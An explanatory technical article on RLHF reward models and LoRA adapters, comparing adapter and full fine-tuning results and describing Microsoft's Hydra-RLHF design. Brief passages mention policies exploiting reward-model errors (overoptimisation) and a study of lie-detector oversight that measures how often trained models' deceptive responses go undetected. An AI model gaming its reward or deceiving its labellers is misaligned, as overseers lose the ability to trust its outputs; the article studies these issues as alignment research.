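# Adapters for reward modelling and for serving many behaviours from one base model

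## What reward models, adapters and a shared base are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human choices between pairs of responses, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. An adapter is a small set of trained weights that changes the behaviour of a large pretrained network, called the base model, whose own weights stay frozen. A reward model is usually a language model itself, so it can be an adapter on the same base that generates the text. One copy of that base in memory can support many adapters at once.

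RLHF for language models dates from the late 2010s. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the reward model started as a copy of the language model being trained, on the reasoning that judging text requires understanding it. Most later work followed the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking gave a set of pairs with a preferred and a rejected response. OpenAI trained the reward model on those pairs, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model learns from labels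 that people often disagree on.

### The four models in the training loop

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Nobody tells it what the number should be. The training signal is a comparison, and the usual loss for one pair comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into ratings:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

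The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the score difference into a probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response. Suppose the model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The strength of the correction is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, so a reward has no natural zero, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

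The policy is the language model that reinforcement learning is meant to improve. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without a brake this tends to end in overoptimisation: the score keeps climbing while the real quality of the responses falls, because the policy has found errors in the reward model. The standard brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model:

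total reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a β of 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models. If each token in a 100-token response is about 22% more probable under the policy than under the reference model, the log of the probability ratio for the whole response is about 20. At β = 0.05 the penalty is then 1.0, which reduces a raw score of 2.0 to 1.0. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) points out that the penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

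The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which ran several rounds of training, each new round used the previous round's final policy as its reference. In the same paper, the KL penalty applies at every token, but the reward model's score is given only at the last one.

A single score at the end of 300 tokens does not show which of them earned it. A fourth model, called the value model or critic, therefore estimates the expected final reward at each token. PPO compares the outcome with that estimate and raises the probability of tokens that led to better than expected results. The value model generally has the same architecture as the reward model and starts from its weights, but the two learn from different targets. The reward model trains once, on a fixed set of comparisons, while the value model has to keep learning during the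 run because the expected reward of an unfinished response changes whenever the policy does.

A full PPO run thus involves four language models. PPO updates the policy and the value model, but only runs inference on the reward model and the reference model. The four models can differ in size. OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

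Training recipes have since become much more elaborate. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes leading models as the product of many rounds of training, with much of the reinforcement learning now devoted to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Learned reward models are still used where no such check exists. For example, the final stage of DeepSeek R1's training used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences.

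### Bottleneck adapters and LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task requires another full-size model. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the pretrained weights fixed and inserting small trainable modules between the network's layers. Each module reduces its input to fewer dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it to the input. At first, the modules leave their inputs almost unchanged, so training starts close to the original network's behaviour. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, BERT with these modules averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, and each task added weights equal to 3.6% of the original model's. Nine tasks required 1.3 times the original number of weights in total, compared with nine times for full fine-tuning.

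The modules have a price at run time, because the hardware must work through them in sequence with the existing layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured it on GPT-2 medium: for single short requests, bottleneck adapters made a pass 21 to 30% slower. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, places the change alongside an existing weight matrix W:

W′ = W + AB

LoRA freezes the weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, A and B. If W has h rows and d columns, A is h by r and B is r by d, where r, the rank, is small. For an input x, the output is xW + xAB. The product xA contains only r numbers, so at rank 8 the adapter's contribution, xAB, depends on just eight weighted sums of the input. LoRA can therefore make a large change to a layer, but only along a few directions. Either A or B starts at zero, so AB is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like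 the base.

A rank-8 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with four such attention matrices in each, so adapting all 128 takes 8.4 million weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the adapter takes about 17 MB and the base about 13.5 GB, some 800 times as much. Many adapters are bigger. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, put the common size at 1 to 2% of the model, and the example would reach 1% at about rank 64. Hu and colleagues used a smaller adapter relative to the model for GPT-3, where rank 4 on two of the four attention matrices cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

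### Turning a frozen base into a reward model

A language model ends in a layer that converts its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a probability for every possible next token. A reward model replaces that layer with a reward head, which converts the state into one score. *CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for cultural propriety, gives the common form:

r(x, y) = w · h_last + b

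Here h_last is the internal state at the last token, and w and b are the weights of the trained head. If the state has 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,097 weights. The state at the last token can represent the whole response because each token's state draws on all the tokens before it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as wasting the scores that the head would give at earlier tokens. This setup doesn't require an adapter, and *CRISP* trained all the weights of its reward models, which have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

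Of the ways to keep the base frozen, training only the head takes the least compute. The internal states are then fixed features, and the Bradley–Terry loss reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected response. With a fixed quadratic penalty on the weights, this problem is strictly convex, so it has a single best solution that training can reach from any starting point. However, the head can only reweight what the base already encodes and cannot create a distinction that the features lack. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues for accepting this limitation because the base has seen vast amounts of text and its features generalise, so updating only the head takes little compute and may even be more robust.

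Training a LoRA adapter along with the head also changes the features that the head receives. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this design, with a LoRA adapter for the reward model and a new scoring layer trained in full. The head cannot be a low-rank correction because the base has no scoring layer to correct. It starts from random weights, and anyone who stores or ships the adapter has to include it.

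*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares both designs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with LoRA at rank 32. It measures accuracy on held-out pairs from the training collection, Unified-Feedback, and on two unfamiliar sets. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy for the head alone, then for LoRA plus head.

| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
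|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 / 66.1 | 68.8 / 65.1 | 67.6 / 67.7 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.8 | 68.6 / 70.3 | 68.2 / 69.1 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 73.4 | 69.5 / 71.2 |

Increasing the training data from 40,000 to 400,000 pairs did not improve the frozen base's accuracy on familiar text, while the LoRA model gained more than three points. The head does not explain this difference, because Yang and colleagues gave the frozen base a nonlinear head, which is more flexible than the LoRA model's linear one. With only 8,000 pairs, however, the frozen base did better on HHH-Alignment. They attribute this to the LoRA model's random head, which sends poor corrections into the network early in training and distorts useful features. That explanation fits the result, but the result comes from one test set, and MT-Bench shows no difference with the same number of pairs. As a remedy, they kept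 the original language-model layer and trained it to continue predicting text alongside the reward, which raised accuracy with 8,000 pairs to 69.0, 71.9 and 69.8.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) got much better results from the bare head in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, using models that take images as well as text. Their head on the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 weights. It learned to score a real image caption above a copy with a small error, such as a fence of the wrong colour. They read an intermediate layer, averaged over the response, instead of the last one, and that choice alone added 5.8 percentage points on a 4-billion-parameter model. At 32 billion parameters, the head beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one reward benchmark and roughly matched it on two others. But when they switched to an existing set of curated preference pairs, unfreezing the base recovered 11 points.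 The two papers are compatible if a good base's features already separate true captions from false ones but need some reshaping to capture the mixture of reasons behind ordinary preferences.

Neither design can learn information that is missing from the comparisons. Li and colleagues trained two heads on separate halves of their caption errors. The heads reached similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. Adding trainable weights would not have shown which of the two rewards was intended.

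### Merged and unmerged adapters

Once training ends, a LoRA adapter can be run in two ways. One is to merge it into the base model by computing W + AB once and storing the result. The merged model has the same shape as the base and runs at the same speed. Hu and colleagues emphasised this advantage over bottleneck adapters. Merging suits a model that will do one job for a long time. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) merged the adapters for their reward models in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and these models were nearly as accurate as reward models with all their weights trained.

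But merged adapters no longer share a base. Merging changes every adapted matrix, so ten merged adapters on the 7-billion-parameter model take up ten full copies, or 135 GB. A server can save the space by keeping one copy and subtracting one AB before adding another, but then it can offer only one behaviour at a time, so requests for different adapters have to wait.

The other way is to leave the adapter unmerged and compute xW and xAB separately. Requests for different adapters can then go through W in one batch, and each then gets its own small correction. The same ten adapters need 13.5 GB plus 170 MB. The correction adds arithmetic, but at rank 8 this is about 0.4% of the work of xW at each adapted matrix. The practical difficulty is making a GPU handle many small multiplications of different sizes efficiently. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, wrote special GPU routines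 for this and served thousands of adapters from one machine.

A reward model that shares the base model's weights may still need its own pass through the network. A reward head with no adapter can reuse the internal states the base already computed while processing a response. But a LoRA reward model changes those states, so the text has to go through the network again with the adapter switched on.

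### Memory for training and memory for serving

Training needs memory for the weights, a gradient for each trained weight, the optimiser's records and the activations, which are the intermediate results the backward pass needs. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every trained weight. Li, Zhang and Giannakis cite a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters for full fine-tuning, or about 108 GB for the 7-billion-parameter example. With LoRA, the frozen weights need no gradients or optimiser records, so the total drops to 13.5 GB for the base plus, by the same rule, about 0.13 GB for the adapter. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, roughly the size of the frozen model.

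Activation memory does not shrink in the same proportion, because the training signal for an adapter in an early layer must pass back through all the frozen layers above it. Training only a head also avoids this backward pass through the base, and the base can process each response once and store the features for the head to train on.

An RLHF run with four separate 7-billion-parameter models needs about 243 GB of memory, not counting activations, if it trains the policy and value models in full. Training those two with LoRA instead reduces this to about 54 GB, nearly all of it for the four copies of the base model.

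Serving needs no gradients or optimiser records, but the KV cache takes up GPU memory alongside the weights. A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill), then generates the response one token at a time (decode). Each step uses all the earlier tokens, so to avoid recomputing them the model stores two lists of numbers per token in every layer, the keys and the values. With 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per list, at 16 bits, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, although many newer models use designs that store less. The 17 MB adapter therefore takes as much memory as 32 tokens of conversation, and a single conversation of 2,000 tokens takes as much as 62 adapters. A reward model needs less memory to serve because it processes a finished response in one pass and generates nothing, so it doesn't have to keep a cache through a long decode.

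## Google's comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning

Adapters are useful for reward models and policies only if they perform about as well as full fine-tuning. In *PERL*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google trained both kinds of model on the same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, across a range of tasks, model sizes and LoRA ranks. *PERL* is the first version of the paper discussed above for its merged reward models. The revised version calls the method PE-RLHF, covers six datasets and adds Gemini Pro to the models tested.

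*PERL* uses three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, as base models. From smallest to largest, they are XXS, XS and S. It adds adapters to the attention projections, the matrices that control which earlier tokens each token draws on. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights, stay frozen. At rank 16, the highest rank in the reward-model experiments, LoRA trains about 0.09% of the weights in PaLM 2 S.

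### Accuracy of the reward models

Three of the tasks use pairs of texts. For Reddit summaries, people chose between two summaries of a post. For harmlessness, crowdworkers picked the less harmful of two responses. The helpfulness pairs are Reddit comments, and a comment counts as preferred if it got more votes without having been visible for longer. The other three use labels or ratings for single items: actions on an Android phone, answers to controversial questions rated for neutrality, and the turns of a coffee-ordering chatbot marked thumbs up or down. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out examples.

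| Task (PaLM 2 size) | Full | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (S) | 78.7 | 77.2 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| Harmlessness (S) | 76.6 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| Helpfulness (XS) | 82.0 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| Phone actions (S) | 93.1 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| Neutrality (S) | 85.2 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| Coffee orders (XS) | 96.2 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 96.8 | 96.2 |

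The best adapter beat full fine-tuning on every task except phone actions. But taking the best of four adapter scores, one per rank, gives adapters an advantage over full fine-tuning, which has only one score, because any of the four could be high by luck. Averaging the scores across the four ranks removes this advantage. The adapters then trail by 0.9 points on Reddit summaries and 1.4 on phone actions, and lead by 1.8 on neutrality. Across all six tasks they trail by an average of 0.1 points, which is better evidence of parity than the best-of-four scores.

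Rank has no consistent effect. Accuracy rises with rank on phone actions, falls on helpfulness and neutrality, and rises and falls on the other three tasks. On harmlessness it drops from 79.1% at rank 8 to 75.0% at rank 16, which looks like noise. Every harmlessness accuracy in *PERL* is a multiple of 1/512 after rounding, so the test set probably had 512 pairs. The standard error of an accuracy near 77% would then be about 1.9 points, and rank 4's lead over full fine-tuning, 78.7% against 76.6%, would be 11 pairs. So the experiment cannot rule out a real difference of a point or two in either direction on any single task.

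Sidahmed and colleagues also report that LoRA catches up with full fine-tuning as models grow. On Reddit summaries, rank 4 LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 2.2 points on the smallest model (73.2% against 75.4%) and by 1.3 on the middle one, then led by 1.0 on the largest. Harmlessness shows a similar pattern. On phone actions, however, the best adapter led by 3.1 points on the smallest model and trailed by 0.9 on the largest. These results don't establish a general trend, though small models may well need more care with adapters.

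Some of the tests are also easy. In the coffee data, 86% of the labelled turns got a thumbs up, so a model that always predicted approval would be about 86% accurate. More importantly, all the test examples resemble the training data, and Sidahmed and colleagues leave broader generalisation to later work. Accuracy on such examples is only weak evidence of how the two kinds of reward model would compare on the less familiar responses that a policy generates during reinforcement learning.

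### Memory and speed

Training a reward adapter took about half the peak memory of full fine-tuning on most tasks, ranging from 43% on harmlessness to 67% on coffee orders. In the revised paper, the range is 43 to 74%. The rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters would suggest a larger saving, since the frozen weights take only 2 GB of the 16. Activations, which LoRA reduces much less, probably account for part of the difference.

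Reward adapters trained 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company, has a calculation that roughly predicts this. For an N by N weight matrix, full fine-tuning on one token takes three steps of N² multiplications each:

1. computing the layer's output
2. passing the gradient back to the layer's input
3. computing the gradient for the matrix itself

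LoRA skips the third step but adds about 6NR multiplications for its own two matrices at rank R. The total falls from 3N² to 2N² + 6NR, a reduction of about a third when R is small. That would make training about 1.5 times as fast, which is within Google's range.

Adapters helped less in reinforcement learning, where training a policy was only 1.13 times as fast as with full fine-tuning and used 76 to 77% as much memory. LoRA does not reduce the compute needed to generate responses, score them or calculate the KL penalty, and training still has to keep the frozen reward and reference models in memory.

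The Google design does not remove those extra copies, because it merges the reward adapter into its base before reinforcement learning. Its memory savings therefore come from training fewer weights, and *PERL* provides no evidence about running several adapters on one base.

### Policies trained with adapters

Sidahmed and colleagues trained the policies with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. They first trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and recorded the highest reward-model score each one reached. On PaLM 2 S, the largest model, full fine-tuning reached 2.27 and LoRA reached 2.09, 2.05, 2.14 and 2.18 at ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16. At rank 16, LoRA scored 0.09 lower than full fine-tuning on the largest model, 0.14 lower on the middle one and 0.28 lower on the smallest, where full fine-tuning scored 0.80 and LoRA 0.52.

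If these are ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, the sigmoid of each gap gives the predicted probability that the fully trained policy's summary wins. The shortfall is slight on the largest model, where a gap of 0.09 gives about 52%, and more noticeable on the smallest, where a gap of 0.28 gives about 57%.

The effect of rank is unclear here too. *PERL* describes the Reddit scores as rising monotonically with rank, but rank 4 scored lower than rank 1. The revised paper states in its text that policies improve with rank, but in a table caption that they do not.

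The Reddit scores also have a more basic limitation, because they come from the same reward model that trained the policies. A lower score could mean that the policy learned less, or that it exploited fewer of the reward model's errors. A second experiment, on summaries of text-message conversations, used two independent measures. The first is a model's prediction of whether a human rater would approve of a summary on six criteria, such as grammar and conciseness. The second estimates whether the summary follows from the original messages. Full fine-tuning of the smallest PaLM 2 scored 0.372 and 0.876 on these measures. Every adapter from rank 8 to rank 64 did better on both, and rank 8 did best, at 0.411 and 0.921. The small models trained with adapters therefore came out ahead here, although they had trailed on the training reward for Reddit posts. It's hard to be sure why, because the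 tasks differ and each setting has only one result.

All of these policies learned from fully fine-tuned reward models. *PERL* tests reward adapters and policy adapters separately, so its results don't show whether small drops in performance from each would add up if the two were used together.

In an earlier study, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used PPO to train LLaMA 7B on AlpacaFarm, an open-source platform for RLHF experiments. Using rank-8 LoRA adapters for the policy and value models cut the hardware from eight A100 GPUs to two. The trained policy beat text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in 47.5% of comparisons, and AlpacaFarm's fully fine-tuned policy did so in 46.7%. Before reinforcement learning, the model's win rate was 37.0%, so training with LoRA improved it at least as much as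 full fine-tuning did.

The 0.8-point lead is not evidence that LoRA is better. Each win rate was measured on 805 instructions and has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Sun and colleagues also lacked the resources to run full fine-tuning, so they used the checkpoint released by AlpacaFarm's developers. That checkpoint had trained for the equivalent of 40 steps, while the LoRA policy trained for 100. Settings mattered more than the choice of method. Lowering LoRA's scaling factor, which multiplies the adapter's output, from 64 to 1 reduced the win rate by about 6 points.

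Sun and colleagues also removed the KL penalty and got a win rate of 48.2%, slightly above the 47.5% with it. They suggest that LoRA itself keeps the policy close to its starting point, because most of the weights are frozen. If so, a policy adapter might be less prone to overoptimisation. But they had no full fine-tuning run without the penalty for comparison, and their win rates levelled off after about 100 steps, so the runs may have been too short for the penalty to matter.

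### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab ran a broader comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with ranks from 1 to 512. It measured the loss on each training set instead of scores on particular tasks because the loss is less noisy. It also searched for the best learning rate in every condition. In supervised training, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity. The adapter continues to learn after that point, but each further step achieves less.

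The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts at least one at a disadvantage. In some settings, LoRA also lost more performance than full fine-tuning with large batches, and raising the rank did not help.

The placement of the adapters matters for the Google results. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward adapters at rank 128 (0.24 billion weights) learned better than attention adapters at rank 256 (0.25 billion). Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones gave no further benefit. Attention adapters also did worse than feed-forward adapters in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

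Sidahmed and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both adapted only the attention matrices. Google's reward models still matched full fine-tuning, perhaps because the task is easy to learn or because a test set of a few hundred pairs is too small to reveal a modest gap. The small Reddit policy fell well short of full fine-tuning, and adapting its feed-forward layers would be an obvious thing to try.

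In reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. It argues that this kind of training provides little information for an adapter to store. The policy writes each attempt at a problem itself, so the only new information about what counts as a good answer comes from the single reward at the end. If that reward is only right or wrong, it carries at most one bit. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights.

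A learned reward model gives a graded score, which can carry more than one bit. If the score has 16 distinguishable levels, it carries at most four bits per response, so the same 320,000 attempts would supply at most 1.28 million bits, still fewer than the number of weights in the rank-1 adapter. A lack of capacity is therefore less likely to have caused the gap between Google's policies, though the placement of the adapters or the training settings may still have caused it.

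### How much a set of preference pairs can teach

Thinking Machines Lab did not train reward models, but a similar argument applies to them. Let Δ be the score of response 1 minus the score of response 2. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient has only two possible values:

- if the labeller prefers response 1: −(1 − sigmoid(Δ)) · ∇Δ
- if the labeller prefers response 2: sigmoid(Δ) · ∇Δ

Here ∇Δ is the direction in which changing the weights would increase Δ. A developer could compute both values before the labeller reads anything. The label only determines which of the two is used, so each pair provides at most one bit of information about what people prefer, however long the responses are.

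The capacity of an adapter is harder to estimate. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which neural networks stored about two bits per weight after very long training on artificial facts. The table uses this figure to estimate roughly how far 80,000 pairs and 26 million pairs would fill adapters of different sizes. This estimate extends the argument, and no experiment supports it. The 7B row uses the example model with 128 attention matrices from the previous section.

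| Adapter | Weights | Capacity in bits | 80,000 pairs | 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, all matrices, Llama 8B | 2.7 million | 5.5 million | 1.5% | 4.8 times |
| Rank 4, attention only, 7B | 4.2 million | 8.4 million | 1.0% | 3.1 times |
| Rank 8, all matrices, Llama 8B | 22 million | 44 million | 0.2% | 59% |
| Rank 256, all matrices, Llama 8B | 0.70 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.006% | 1.9% |

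Any of these adapters could easily memorise the labels for 80,000 pairs. With 26 million pairs, the two smallest could not memorise every label, but the rank-8 adapter on all the matrices could, with some capacity left over.

A reward model does not need to memorise every label, because much of what the labels contain is disagreement between labellers. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each labeller independently gave the majority answer with the same probability on every pair, that probability would have to be about 84% to produce this rate of agreement, and each label would contain only about 0.36 bits of information about the majority's preference. The 26 million pairs would then contain about 9.5 million useful bits, close to the capacity of the rank-4 adapter.

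The estimate helps explain why rank made so little difference in the Google experiments. The largest reward dataset, for helpfulness, had about 347,000 training pairs. In later work on PaLM 2, a rank-4 adapter had about 4 million weights, so a rank-1 adapter would have about 1 million and could hold roughly 2 million bits. Even rank 1 probably had several times the capacity that the task could use. If so, *PERL* never tested reward adapters small enough that they might run out of capacity.

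An adapter needs enough capacity for every label, but even then a low-rank change may not be able to represent the right scoring rule, or training may fail to find it. The two-bit figure is also an upper limit for very long training, whereas reward models usually train for only one or two passes through the data.

### Reward adapters in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used adapters for the whole RLHF pipeline, sometimes with very little data. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) trained PaLM 2 to give balanced, informative answers on controversial subjects such as the legal drinking age. Four writers produced 300 examples, some deliberately one-sided, and annotators rated each from 0 to 5. The researchers trained a rank-4 reward adapter on all 300. They trained a policy adapter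 first to imitate the 132 best answers, then by reinforcement learning with the reward adapter's scores as the reward.

A version of Gemini with detailed instructions judged answers on 30 subjects absent from the training data. It rated 99.3% of the adapter policy's answers as neutral, compared with 95.0% for full RLHF. The gap was larger for useful detail. The adapter policy gave supporting details in 85% of answers on familiar subjects and 86% on new ones, while the policy trained with full RLHF fell from 84% to 63%. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning overfits when data are scarce.

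The training settings may have exaggerated the difference. Both reward models were trained for 8,000 steps at the same learning rate, although Thinking Machines Lab later found that full fine-tuning works best at about a tenth of LoRA's rate. The fully fine-tuned policy also had 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the adapter policy had 2,000. The adapter's 4 million weights are more than enough to memorise 300 ratings, so limited capacity can't explain why it generalised better. LoRA may instead have steered training towards a solution that generalises better, or the full models may have been trained at too high a learning rate or for too many steps.

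The study also shows that a good reward adapter does not guarantee a good policy, because reinforcement learning can fail to teach the policy to write the answers that the reward adapter scores highly. Without the imitation stage, the policy adapter produced neutral answers 84% of the time on familiar subjects. Generating ten answers with the base model and keeping the one that the same reward adapter scored highest gave 87%.

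By 2026, LoRA was routine in this kind of work. Li and colleagues describe it in their survey as the standard approach for fine-tuning large models, and *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely used for reinforcement learning on language models. The documentation for TRL, a popular open-source training library, includes Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results.

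Alignment researchers also use adapters as a stand-in for full fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to make preference labels more honest. A lie detector reads a model's internal states and flags responses that may be deceptive. A careful, expensive labeller checks the flagged responses, and a cheaper labeller who can be fooled labels the rest. The labels train a reward model, which trains a policy. When the detector caught 99% of lies, the share of responses with undetected deception fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for one with 405 billion.

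The reward model and the policy are both rank-256 adapters, and the reward model has a linear head. The reward model's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, modified to treat each label as slightly uncertain and to add a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which keeps the average score near zero. Hollinsworth and colleagues stored the frozen base at 4 bits per weight, which let them train the 405-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. In a test on a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate of undetected deception was about the same with 4-bit and 16-bit storage.

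They chose such a high rank so that the adapters would behave like fully fine-tuned models. The capacity estimate supports the choice, because their 65,000 examples would use only a tiny fraction of a rank-256 adapter's capacity. But an adapter with such a high rank saves much less space. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 9% as many weights as the base model and takes up 1.4 GB at 16 bits, compared with 17 MB for the rank-8 example.

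Hollinsworth and colleagues expect their results to represent full fine-tuning, but they did not test this. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to check. It compared the weight matrices from the two methods using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength. The matrices differed markedly in structure, even though LoRA can match full fine-tuning on the task itself. A LoRA reward model and a fully fine-tuned one may therefore have learned different scoring rules, even if they are equally accurate on held-out pairs. Training a policy against each for thousands of steps could expose different errors. Training policies against both and having people judge the results would test this directly.

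## Hydra-RLHF: four training roles on one base model

PPO's four models take about 54 GB at 16 bits if each has its own copy of a 7-billion-parameter base, not counting gradients, optimiser state or activations. With LoRA, those four copies contain only two distinct sets of frozen weights, because the policy is the reference model plus an adapter and the value model is the reward model plus another adapter. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, describe Hydra-RLHF, a Microsoft design that removes the duplicates and then combines the two remaining models into one.

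### Joint training of the language and reward heads

Hydra-RLHF starts with a language model that has two heads. The language head predicts the next token, and the reward head gives a score. Both heads learn at the same time from pairs of responses:

loss = language loss(x, y_chosen) + γ · reward loss(x, y_chosen, y_rejected)

The language loss trains the model to write the preferred response. The reward loss is the standard Bradley–Terry loss, weighted by γ. Santacroce and colleagues found that γ = 0.1 generally worked well. At first the reward head does not yet distinguish the two responses, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With γ = 0.1, this adds only about 0.07 to the total loss.

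This stage updates the shared network itself, so the reward model in Hydra-RLHF is the jointly trained base with its reward head, and scoring uses no adapter. The design also needs one dataset that can train both heads. Standard datasets for supervised fine-tuning don't work because they contain example answers without rejected alternatives.

A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but Hydra-RLHF uses only the eight that contain the best response. It leaves out the other 28 because their "chosen" response is second-best or worse, and the language head would learn to imitate it. A separate reward model could be trained on all 36 pairs.

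### Recovering the reference and reward models

After joint training, Hydra-RLHF freezes the base and adds one adapter for the policy and one for the value model. The program then selects a role by switching adapters on or off:

| Role | Policy adapter | Value adapter | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | on | off | next-token probabilities |
| Value model | off | on | expected reward at each token |
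| Reference model | off | off | next-token probabilities |
| Reward model | off | off | score for the response |

Switching off an adapter recovers the earlier model exactly, because LoRA never changes the frozen weights.

For each batch, the program first generates responses with the policy adapter on. It then switches to the value adapter to estimate the expected reward, and turns both adapters off to compute the reference probabilities and the reward. One pass can supply both because they use the same weights and the same text. PPO then uses these results to update the two adapters.

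Santacroce and colleagues also tried the switching without the joint training. This version, Dynamic LoRA, needs two base copies, one for the policy and reference models and one for the value and reward models. It saved about 20% of memory and performed as well as ordinary LoRA-PPO, which is expected because switching doesn't change the calculation. Going from two copies to one is riskier because a single network must learn both language and reward.

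### Memory and speed

Santacroce and colleagues measured the saving for Llama 7B on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. The figures below are for one GPU, with 800-token sequences from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. "Hydra" is the full design with two adapters, and "Joined Hydra" uses one adapter for both the policy and the value model.

| | LoRA-PPO | Joined Hydra | Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|
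| Batch size | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Model memory (GB) | 53.2 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Activation memory (GB) | 12.5 | 51.4 | 52.8 |
| Total memory (GB) | 68.0 | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| Inference, seconds per sample | 17.23 | 4.63 | 4.88 |
| Update, seconds per sample | 1.52 | 0.38 | 1.59 |
| Total, seconds per sample | 18.75 | 5.01 | 6.47 |

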